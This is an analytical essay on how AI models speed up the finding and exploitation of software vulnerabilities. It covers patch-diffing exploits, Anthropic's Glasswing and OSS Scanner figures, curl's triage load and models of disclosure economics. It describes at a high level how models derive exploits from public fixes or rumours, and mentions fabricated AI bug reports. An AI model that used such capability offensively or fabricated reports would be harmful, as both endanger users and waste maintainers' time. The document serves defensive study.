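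AI can't explain most of the fall. The average dropped by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023, long before any model could do what Mythos Preview did in Xiao's experiment. Figures for N-days alone would be more useful. In 2023, attackers were most likely to exploit an N-day within a month of the fix, and they had exploited nearly all of the 41 N-days within six months. That was fast enough to catch many organizations, but far slower than in the experiments, where it took hours.

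Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a September study covering January to August 2026, is a better source on AI's effect. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, a news article on the study, that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the full year would reach about 210. Google attributes the increase to attackers rapidly exploiting high-risk flaws and says there has been no flood of new zero-days. This is roughly what we would expect if AI is helping attackers work from published fixes.

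Google's researchers write only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI to analyze fixes than to discover new zero-days. Attackers may also simply have had more flaws to choose from, since the number of newly published flaws doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The acceleration also began before this year's models. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited had already doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146.

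Individual cases suggest that some attackers now work about as fast as researchers do in laboratory tests. Early in 2026, an AI research agent found a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. Google saw one attack group exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more within seven. A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios that his team had watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public, then aim it at government customers. He said most organizations would not have met to approve the fix by then.

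Attackers are also doing very well with old flaws, so speed is only part of the problem. Verizon looked at 991 flaws in CISA's catalog for which one of its partners could detect attacks over the previous year. Nearly half were under attack almost every day, and 80% of those dated from before 2024. Defenders have had about two years to install the fixes for these older flaws, so it no longer matters whether an exploit took an hour or a month to build.

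### When a rumor is enough

An attacker can start even before the repaired code becomes public, as a maintainer of OCaml, a programming language, found in August 2026. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the maintainer, who knew only roughly what a flaw was about and had AI agents look for it. The agents found a way to exploit it well before the public fix was available. KIberblick also reports that someone scanned an OCaml maintainer's proposed security fix ten minutes after it was posted.

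This is one person's experience with software they know very well, so it doesn't show that any rumor about any program would be enough. But there is good reason to expect the result to hold more widely, because an attacker who has heard a rumor can search one program and expect to find a flaw. Xint's testers were in a similar position, since they knew there was a flaw to find.

The finding complicates coordinated disclosure, which depends on secrecy. Under an embargo, the people who know about a flaw agree to say nothing about it until a set date. They can include the finder, the maintainers and everyone who distributes the software. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that open-source projects would need new processes because their embargoes don't work when flaws can be discovered this quickly. Previously, a careless remark from one participant might have done little harm without the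 technical details. Now it matters more who is told, and a shorter embargo looks safer even if it leaves some participants unprepared.

### Closing the gap, and what it costs

The most visible response has been to release fixes more often. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Google planned to release a new version of Chrome every two weeks instead of every four, starting in September 2026, according to SANS, a security training organization. Both browsers now get some kind of update every week.

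A roughly weekly release schedule didn't stop GLM 5.3, which attacked six Firefox versions that came out over about 40 days. Still, faster releases leave attackers less time. If building an exploit takes two days, an attacker has 17 days to use it when the fix waits 19 days for release, but at most five when the fix waits no more than a week. Faster releases also leave less time for testing. Ament and colleagues recommend moving security fixes more quickly from the beta version, which volunteers try out, to the version that everyone uses. But the beta version exists to catch mistakes, and a browser update that breaks a hospital's booking system will make its staff more reluctant to install the next one.

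Another option is to keep a fix private until it is ready to ship. This would have prevented the first stage of the attacks on Firefox. It would also work much better than Mozilla's habit of describing security fixes as ordinary improvements, since GLM 5.3 recognized them as security fixes anyway. Companies with closed software normally keep fixes private. Open-source projects that did so would lose outside review and testing of the fix, which they rely on, and small projects would need private systems that they may not have. Secrecy also ends on the day of release. The Windows experiment shows that a model can work out the flaw from the finished program, so everyone who has not yet installed the update is then exposed.

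Ament and colleagues also advise against publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. That makes sense for attacks like the ones on Firefox, but it leaves a known flaw unrepaired for longer. GLM 5.3 found the same unpublished flaw in every attempt, so we can't be confident that nobody else will find the unrepaired one.

Organizations can also install fixes before there is proof of an attack, and some already do. Verizon found that defenders repaired 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025 before CISA listed those flaws as exploited, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share repaired in advance fell from 17% to 12%. Installing every fix immediately would mean more restarts and more broken systems, and choosing which to install first is difficult when even Microsoft's ratings can be wrong about which flaws attackers will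 exploit.

None of these measures does much for equipment that can't be updated quickly. Epoch AI is especially worried about routers and phones, where a fix can take weeks or months to arrive. Xiao and colleagues point to medical devices and industrial control systems, which often have fixed maintenance windows or depend on the vendor for every update. Faster releases can even put these machines at greater risk. If a hospital's scanner shares a component with ordinary computers, releasing a fix earlier protects the computers but also reveals the flaw to attackers earlier, while the scanner still has to wait for its vendor's update.

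## Can defenders fix flaws as fast as AI finds them?

Before anyone can install a fix, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, then write and release the fix. Some companies have done this for hundreds of AI-found flaws within weeks. Open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers, have been much slower, and their backlog is growing.

Most of the evidence comes from Project Glasswing, the program that gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview. It has two parts, which people often mix up when they quote its results. Partner organizations search their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source projects, reports what it finds to the maintainers, and publishes how many findings have reached each stage.

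### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026 the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and had 23,019 candidate flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. The model rated 6,202 of these candidates high or critical, the two most serious grades.

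Human checkers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as both real and serious. If that share holds for the rest, the 6,202 candidates contain almost 3,900 serious flaws.

Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and 75 of those had a patch. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

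Seventy-five was low partly because most of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days. Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But it conceded that the number also reflected a real problem. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Reports that maintainers have no time to read don't protect anyone, and they can delay work on more urgent ones.

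The table compares total flaws of every severity. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
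| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic for everything at once, so it sent them unreviewed findings, 1,129 by May and 3,225 by November.

The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled between the two dates, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Patches grew faster than anything else in the table, and the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%. But maintainers patched only about 100 flaws a month, while Anthropic reported about 650. At that rate of patching, it would take nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

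Four years is probably too pessimistic, because the count misses some patches and some reports don't need one. It's also unfair to expect patches already for flaws that Anthropic reported in October. But most older reports also lack a known patch. By 2 November, the 1,596 reports made before 22 May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 60% of them would still have no known patch. Some of those reports were unchecked and may have been wrong, so the share of real flaws still unpatched could be a good deal lower.

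Anthropic has a backlog of its own. Of the 6,009 findings that outside firms had confirmed by November, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it has not reported many others because it lacks the capacity. No outside firm had reviewed about 31,600 of the candidates, up from 21,119 in May.

### The VulnCheck audit

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about vulnerabilities, gives a much harsher account. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had 37,966 findings by 2 November, had made 7,349 public and marked just 217 as fixed, which Garrity calls "a staggering failure".

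The last two of those numbers come from Anthropic's ledger, which is separate from its dashboard. Each of the 7,349 entries starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of a finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can use the hash to check that the company didn't alter them. So "made public" mostly means that the hash is public. The project's name and the type of flaw stay secret until the disclosure period ends.

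The fix rate of 0.6% (217 of 37,966) is a poor measure of how maintainers are doing, because they have never heard about most of the 37,966. The true number of fixes is also probably well above the ledger's 217. The dashboard lists 629, and VulnCheck itself had traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic. A CVE number doesn't prove that a fix exists, but maintainers usually publish the two together.

The same problem affects Garrity's claim that fixing has almost stopped. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patches when the ledger showed 202. The dashboard has gained 208 since then, while the ledger gained only 15 between early September and November. Garrity suspected that Anthropic was not reviewing the ledger properly, and it is fair to complain that two of the company's own records disagree by a factor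 of three.

The audit also emphasizes the number of duplicates in the ledger, which rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own findings, so the company had counted the same flaw twice. Garrity takes the increase as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. That does happen, though the duplicates don't measure it. In September, the ledger included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

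Duplicates among Anthropic's own reports are less alarming than rediscovery by strangers, but they were still a nuisance for maintainers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic said in October it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk. The November count is 3,225, and Anthropic says it lowered its totals after finding that many of the reported flaws were duplicates of each other. About a third of those bulk reports appear to have been repeats or findings that Anthropic later withdrew.

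KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also checked the audit against the dashboard and concluded that part of the criticism holds, including the complaint about severity, while part rests on a misreading. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had graded, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The outside firms had also marked down many of Claude's ratings, so maintainers' irritation doesn't fully explain the gap.

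Each of these parties has a stake in the numbers. Anthropic sells the model and benefits from large totals. VulnCheck sells data on which flaws attackers use, so it has a commercial reason to argue that raw counts of findings matter little. Maintainers save themselves work when they give a flaw a low grade. Of these figures, the number of released patches is the hardest to inflate.

### 129,000 flaws in partners' own code

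In October Anthropic published a figure much larger than the open-source totals. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, plus 5,500 from open-source scanning between April and October. More than 33,000 of them, about a quarter, had a high or critical rating.

These totals are consistent with VulnCheck's 217 because they count different things. The 129,000 are flaws of all severities, mostly in the partners' own code, and "verified" means only that someone confirmed them. The 217 are fixes to other people's software, recorded in an incomplete ledger. KIberblick points out that the ledger doesn't include flaws that a partner finds in its own product and quietly repairs.

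The 129,000 is also much harder to check. It comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic's guess about its own product is that the true impact is at least five times higher. Partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer, so multiplying their results could exaggerate the total. A large number is believable, since Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. But the survey result gives little information about how quickly partners fix what they find.

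Mozilla provides better evidence of fixing. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and repaired 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, Firefox 150. As a baseline, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks of work in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser. The twelvefold increase may not all come from the better model, because Mozilla may also have searched for longer or in more places, but the cause matters little to the question of whether defenders can fix what is found.

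In the three weeks after the launch of Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's own code and drafts repairs, companies used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone can buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is more than three times as many as the open-source program had recorded by November, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic gives no breakdown by severity or number of customers. The companies fixed flaws quickly without Mythos Preview, but they did need permission to change the code and staff to approve the changes.

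Anthropic gives much the same explanation. A company can fix its own code without reporting the bug privately, waiting for a reply or negotiating a publication date. Its engineers know what the program is for, who can reach it and which inputs an outsider controls, so they can often tell quickly whether a bug is dangerous. Someone outside the company has to explain the danger at length in a report.

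### Forty-five reports for curl

The open-source side of the problem is easiest to see at curl, the heavily checked data-transfer library in which Mythos Preview had found little, because its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes almost everything that happens to the project. In late October, curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. On 5 November, it received one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and 44 as low.

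Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the project's verdict on all of them:

- five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 were "just bugs"
- three were not even bugs
- one was completely wrong

VulnCheck had questioned Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate by citing an earlier count, in which 19 of 34 reports were rejected. The full results suggest that each side is partly right. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem in the code, which is close to what the outside firms find, but only five (11%) identified what curl considers a vulnerability. Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside what the project tries to protect against. The rate is therefore a good measure of whether the model is inventing problems, but a much weaker measure of whether a report needs a maintainer's urgent attention.

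Curl is a hard test, partly because the project recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which an early version of the scanner did better. Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, checked 97 findings rated high or critical from 48 projects. Eighty-five met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. The scanner seems to be much more useful for serious findings than for the many minor ones.

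Stenberg (2026) estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that it takes hours to days to understand a report and decide whether it describes a vulnerability, and that better reports take longer. Maintainers can quickly dismiss a badly written fake, but they have to think carefully about a technically correct report on an odd combination of settings. Once they confirm a flaw, they can usually fix it quickly.

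Curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws, on 1 February 2026 because it had been receiving so many fabricated AI reports. By October, Stenberg (2026) described the reports in *ignore the slop* as "typically accurate and correct", though far too wordy. Ignoring them would leave users exposed, and some of curl's developers sell support contracts that promise secure releases. Better AI has therefore increased the amount of work by making the reports worth reading.

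Anthropic is only one of many senders. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Daniel's week* that curl received about 10 new reports a day during one stretch of October, and that sorting them took most of a week. To cope, the project has asked people since 26 October to post low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to use those flaws, but sees no way to avoid it. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below the "high" grade, so the change makes most of the work public while keeping the most dangerous flaws private.

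Curl is better off than many projects, since it has several experienced maintainers and some income. Stenberg lists more than two dozen other projects with the same problem, including the Linux kernel, Python, Django and Wireshark.

OSS Scanner will not relieve maintainers, at least in its present form. Anthropic launched the service in October because people could not check findings fast enough. By then, its reviewers had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The scanner sends findings straight to maintainers, who check them themselves. Flaws reach the people who can fix them sooner, but the total amount of checking stays the same. Anthropic acknowledges this on its *OSS Scanner* page and recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with their serious reports.

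It can work well for such a project. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including raw output from the model, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly liked reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify those right away. Projects can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to grade severity, which might prevent some reports like those curl rejected. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

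### How good are AI-written fixes?

Maintainers might catch up if AI could both find flaws and fix them. DARPA, the US defense research agency, tested whether AI systems could do both without human help in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025. DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs. By its count, the finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of those. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA hadn't planted and produced patches for 11 of them.

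Those systems are more than a year old, so today's should do better. But the contest accepted a patch if it stopped the attack and the program still passed its tests. Tests never cover everything users do with a program, and a maintainer has to worry about the rest. For this reason, human researchers reviewed every fix from CodeMender, a Google DeepMind AI agent that repairs flaws and rewrites risky code, before submitting it. The agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in the six months before the company announced it in October 2025.

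Curl's experience supports that caution. Many of its 45 reports came with a suggested patch. Stenberg found that some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. The most worrying report was the one that was completely wrong. A maintainer who accepted its patch automatically would have replaced safe code with code containing the vulnerability the report warned about.

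One bad patch in 45 reports isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. The Hacker News cites work by the security firms 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-generated patches can introduce new risks. It also gives a Veracode figure of roughly 44%, but that is for AI code generation in general. The failure rate for security fixes may be different, because repairing a known flaw is a narrower task than writing a new program, and there is often a working exploit to test the repair against.

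Fixes written by people are not always complete either. Whenever curl announces a set of repaired flaws, researchers now feed the fixes to their AI models to look for gaps and for similar mistakes nearby. AI may prove as useful for checking human patches as for writing new ones. For now, developers of these tools expect a person to make the final decision. Claude Security drafts a patch for each confirmed finding, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Security* page, nothing ships without the customer's approval.

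### The work that still needs people

AI has made finding flaws much faster. It has also made flaws easier to reproduce, since a report can include a working demonstration. AI can also draft a fix, but people still decide whether a bug matters, check that the fix is safe and release it.

Making reports quicker to assess could save maintainers more time than automating patches. Suppose, with invented times, that assessing a report takes six hours and writing a fix takes two. Curl's 45 reports would then take 270 hours to assess, and the 41 real problems would take 82 hours to fix. An AI that wrote every fix perfectly would save at most 82 of the 352 hours, or 23%, and less after counting the time someone spent reading the patches. Halving assessment time would save 135 hours. Reports would take less time to assess if they were shorter, came with proof, and left out bugs that could never hurt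 a real user.

A company that scans its own code faces the same costs. Stenberg quotes an example from the security vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers spend 30 minutes checking each one would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

Several AI companies are helping to fund this work. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, notes that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, funded $12.5 million in grants in March 2026 to help open-source maintainers triage and repair flaws. TNW (2026) reported that in August Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security. The credits are split among patching flaws in widely used projects, automating such work, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack.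 However, credits pay for AI use, and maintainers are mainly short of human time.

The cost may not be huge. At about $72 an hour, the rate implied by Contrast Security's example, spending a full working day on each of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates would cost about $22 million. That is less than a quarter of the $100 million in free usage that came with Glasswing, and the companies could afford it. Finding people who know a particular project well enough to judge its flaws is harder, and many projects have only a handful of them. Funding can let those few work on the project full time and train others, but new maintainers need time to learn the code, and the reports are already arriving.

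## Does finding more flaws make software safer?

Checking and repairing thousands of AI-found flaws makes sense only if each repair leaves attackers worse off, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does. If a program contains almost endless flaws, removing a few hundred changes little. And if nobody else would have found a particular flaw, publishing a fix reveals it to attackers.

### The case for leaving flaws alone

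In 2004, the security researcher Eric Rescorla used both points to question the whole business of flaw-hunting. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked readers to imagine being the first person to find a flaw in a popular program. If the finder tells the maker, a fix comes out, the flaw becomes public, and attackers go after everyone who hasn't installed the fix. Call the cost of those public attacks *P*. If the finder keeps quiet, perhaps nobody else ever finds the flaw and it does no harm. But an attacker may find it, use it secretly for a while at a cost of *S*, and then lose the secret, which leads to the public attacks as well. If *p* is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, telling the maker reduces the expected cost of attacks only when

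*p* × (*S* + *P*) > *P*

With *p* at 50%, secret attacks must do more damage than public ones for disclosure to be worthwhile. With *p* at 10%, they must do more than nine times as much. Rescorla expected secret attacks to be the smaller problem, because few people know about the flaw and heavy use would soon reveal it. Public attacks can go on for months while people put off installing the fix.

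A lot therefore depends on *p*, which Rescorla estimated by checking whether flaws were running out. If a program has few flaws and people keep removing them, new discoveries should become rarer, and someone will probably find any given flaw before long. If discoveries keep coming at the same rate, the program must have a huge number of flaws, and two people will seldom find the same one. Rescorla looked for a slowdown in discoveries using 1,391 flaws from a public database. He found no clear one in any of the four programs he examined closely, which included Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they had entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a convincing decline. His most optimistic estimate was that half of the flaws disappeared in about 2.5 years, but the data were also consistent with no decline at all.

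Rescorla was not convinced that disclosure was worthwhile even if attackers eventually find every flaw (*p* = 100%). The inequality always holds in that case, but it ignores the benefit of delaying attacks. Economists usually discount future costs by 3–12% a year. Given how slowly flaws turned up in his data, later attacks would count for only 66–89% of what they would cost today. To outweigh this, secret attacks would have to add 12–52% to the total cost, and Rescorla thought even 10% unlikely.

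He concluded that some of the effort should go into responding to known flaws instead. He also noted that automatic updates reduce *P*, which makes disclosure more attractive, and that attackers who can quickly turn a fix into an attack increase *P*, which makes disclosure less attractive. Both have happened since then, and the answer now differs a lot between kinds of software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a browser updates so quickly that public attacks do only a tenth as much damage as secret ones. Disclosure is then worthwhile if *p* is above 9%. For a hospital scanner whose vendor takes months to update it, public attacks might do four times as much damage as secret ones, and *p* would have to be above 80%.

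Rescorla's argument covered only the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw, so it does not apply to everything that AI now does. He thought that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile, and that fixing flaws without revealing them could be too, if makers could stop attackers from working out the flaw from the fix. The Windows experiment with Mythos Preview suggests that this is now much harder, at least once a fix has gone out to users. A maker can still remove a flaw quietly before releasing the software, because no user has the flaw yet.

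### Do flaws run out?

Rescorla's database often didn't record which old versions of a program contained a flaw, so he could not reliably tell how old the flaw was. In a 2006 reply, *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter dated flaws by tracing them by hand through the code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers were known for taking security seriously. They started with the version released in May 1998 and followed its flaws for seven and a half years.

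People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. The flaws seemed to be running out, but slowly. Half of those found had survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws by the end, though only one of the seven statistical models they tried fitted the data well enough to use.

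The two papers differ mainly on whether the decline in the supply of flaws is real. Both are compatible with a supply that takes two or three years to halve, although a half-life and the median age of the flaws found so far are not quite the same measure. Ozment and Schechter deliberately chose OpenBSD as a favorable case. If it had shown no decline, they would not have expected one in less careful projects, but a decline in OpenBSD doesn't show that other software improves too. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* They concluded that both became more secure over time, though developers were not necessarily writing safer new code.

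All of these studies count reported flaws, and the number of reports depends on how hard people look. For example, the OpenSSL project, which maintains an encryption library that much of the web relies on, put far more work into security after the discovery of a serious flaw called Heartbleed. By the end of 2016, it had found and fixed 91 flaws. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), a low number of known flaws may only mean that a project isn't looking hard for them.

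Better tools can have the same effect as more effort. In the Firefox data that Shi and colleagues studied, which end in 2020, the browser appeared to be getting safer. Mozilla has since found 271 vulnerabilities while testing Mythos Preview. Some were probably in newer code, but finding so many makes it hard to treat a falling rate of reports as proof that few flaws remain, since people may have found most of what their tools could find.

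### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rescorla had assumed that people search more or less at random, so every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. Thor Lancelot Simon (2004), in a mailing-list discussion with the same title as the paper, objected that in his experience others were likely to find much the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Heartbleed was a later example in Simon's favor. It had gone unnoticed for about two years when a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently, within days of each other.

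Two studies tried to measure how common this is. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had unusual access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had found and made public. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) took more than 2,600 flaws from public and company records and counted how many had been reported by at least two independent parties.

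| Study | Flaws | Found by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Private zero-days, within 90 days | 0.87% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private zero-days, within a year | 5.76% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private zero-days, over 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL | 3.4% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 21.9% |

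Herr and colleagues put the overall rate at 12.7%. An earlier version of their paper gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox because they had counted some duplicates that Google's testing software generated or that the same person had sent twice. The OpenSSL figure rests on two duplicates among 57 flaws, so it is very uncertain.

The studies probably differ because they looked at different people. The researchers behind RAND's collection wanted flaws they could exploit, and Ablon and Bogart suspect that they searched in different places and with different methods than people who report flaws to get them fixed. People who report flaws in Chrome often use tools similar to each other's and to Google's. But Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if it came before the flaw became public. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of repeat discoveries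 came within a month of the first report. If makers had taken longer to fix the flaws, others would have had more time to find them.

Neither study measures how often two groups of attackers secretly hold the same flaw, which a government would most want to know when deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. According to Herr and colleagues, the Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA tools included five serious flaws, and someone else had already found and used one of them. That would be a 20% overlap, but they warn against relying on five flaws that may not be typical of the NSA's collection.

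None of these rates refutes Rescorla on its own. If *p* is 12.7%, secret attacks have to do about seven times as much damage as public ones for disclosure to be worthwhile. Even at 40%, they have to do 1.5 times as much. The rates do favor disclosure for software with fast automatic updates, like the browser in the example above, where *p* only had to exceed 9%.

AI has probably raised *p* since 2017, because so many people now search with the same few models. GLM 5.3, for example, kept finding the same unpublished Firefox flaw. Different models may find fewer of the same flaws, but it is still risky to assume that a flaw an AI model found this month will stay secret for 6.9 years, the average life Ablon and Bogart estimated for the exploits in their collection.

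### First worse, then better

While Rescorla considered what to do with one flaw, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put increasing effort into finding flaws. They concluded that growing investment helps offense at first and defense later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They found the same pattern in a simple model of ground invasions, so it isn't unique to software.

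When attackers and defenders both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the defenders' repairs hardly affect what attackers can use. If both sides double their efforts from that level, attackers end up with almost twice as many usable flaws. When both search very thoroughly, defenders know about nearly everything attackers could find and can fix it first.

A simplified version of this argument fits into one formula. Suppose a piece of software has *N* flaws and attackers find a share *a* of them. Defenders search independently, find a share *d*, and fix a share *f* of what they find, where "fix" includes getting the repair installed. The number of flaws that attackers can use is

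*N* × *a* × (1 − *d* × *f*)

The table shows the result for 1,000 flaws. All numbers are illustrative. The defenders search five times as well as the attackers until they have found every flaw.

| Attackers find (*a*) | Defenders find (*d*) | Usable if *f* = 10% | Usable if *f* = 90% | Usable if *f* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 50% | 95 | 55 | 51 |
| 20% | 100% | 180 | 20 | 2 |
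| 100% | 100% | 900 | 100 | 10 |

At the top, fixing makes almost no difference, because defenders know about only one in 20 of the flaws attackers have found. Once both sides are ten times better at searching, attackers have 55 usable flaws if defenders fix 90% of what they find, and 95 if they fix 10%. When both sides can find every flaw, only fixing matters, and attackers are left with *N* × (1 − *f*) usable flaws.

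When defenders fix 90% of the flaws they find, the number rises from 10 to 55, falls to 20, and then climbs to 100. The final rise happens because defenders have nothing left to discover while attackers are still finding flaws. So defenders who search better than attackers and fix 90% of what they find can still end up worse off than they started. In this example, they have to fix 99% to get back to 10.

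If both sides always find the same share of flaws, the second climb disappears, and better searching helps defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find. If they fix 90%, the number of usable flaws peaks at about 278, when each side has found 56% of the total, and then falls to 100. If they fix half or less, there is no peak, and better searching keeps helping attackers. Fixing more than half is hard. By November, only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers had a known patch, though the true share is probably higher.

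*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a report from the think tank CSET, reached a similar view using separate models of phishing, flaw discovery, and the race between patching and exploitation. The report varied the models' inputs to represent possible technological advances. It found that better flaw discovery could help attackers more than defenders, and that automating exploits would help attackers more than automating patch writing would help defenders. But installing patches faster could matter more than either.

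That last result makes sense in terms of *f*, because an AI that writes a perfect patch in a second adds little to *f* if no one installs the patch for six weeks. Lohn and Jackson wrote before AI models could do most of this work, so they had to guess how large the advances would be. Their finding about installation seems the most likely to hold, because it depends on a delay that has since become longer.

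### Where the formula goes wrong

Real attackers and defenders don't search independently, and how much their searches overlap matters a great deal. In the second row of the table, where *f* is 90%, attackers can use 55 flaws if the searches are independent. They can use only 10 if defenders find every flaw that attackers find, perhaps because both sides use the same model, and all 100 if the two sides look in completely different places.

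Overlap therefore makes it harder to keep a flaw secret, but it helps defenders fix the flaws that attackers will use. RAND's figure of about 6% a year may reassure a government with a stockpile of zero-days, but it also suggests that a year of public flaw-hunting removes very few of the flaws that skilled private researchers have found. If AI makes attackers and defenders search in more similar ways, each repair is more likely to remove a flaw that attackers would have used.

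The formula also treats *N* as fixed, but each stronger model can find flaws that earlier ones couldn't, which increases *N*. Defenders who have almost finished with one model's findings may then be back near the top of the table, with new flaws and a low *d*.

Programmers also keep adding flaws. Of the 140 flaws reported in OpenBSD during Ozment and Schechter's study, programmers had added 53 after the study began. If new flaws arrive at a steady rate, the average number open at any time equals the number added each month times the average number of months each stays open. If programmers add 50 flaws a month and each stays open for six months, there are 300 open flaws. Cutting the six months to two would reduce that to 100, as would catching two-thirds of the flaws before release. Searching old code more thoroughly helps only if it shortens how long flaws stay open.

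Finally, the formula counts every flaw equally. Rescorla tested whether serious flaws disappeared faster than others and found that, if anything, they disappeared slightly more slowly. Counting flaws equally can also make progress look better than it is, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose each usable flaw has a 10% chance of working against a particular company. With 55 such flaws, the chance that at least one works is 99.7%. Removing 45 of them, more than four-fifths, reduces that chance by only about a third, to 65%.

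### Flaws in a queue

Two papers from 2026, which share some authors, treat flaws as jobs waiting in a queue, since new flaws keep arriving and the people who fix them have limited time.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each flaw waits until someone either patches or exploits it, and that attackers succeed more often as the number of waiting flaws grows. In one example, 100 flaws arrive per unit of time. Attackers exploit 84 if defenders can patch only 10, about seven if they can patch 100, and 0.3 if they can patch 200. A small change in patching capacity can have a large effect when capacity is close to the number of new flaws.

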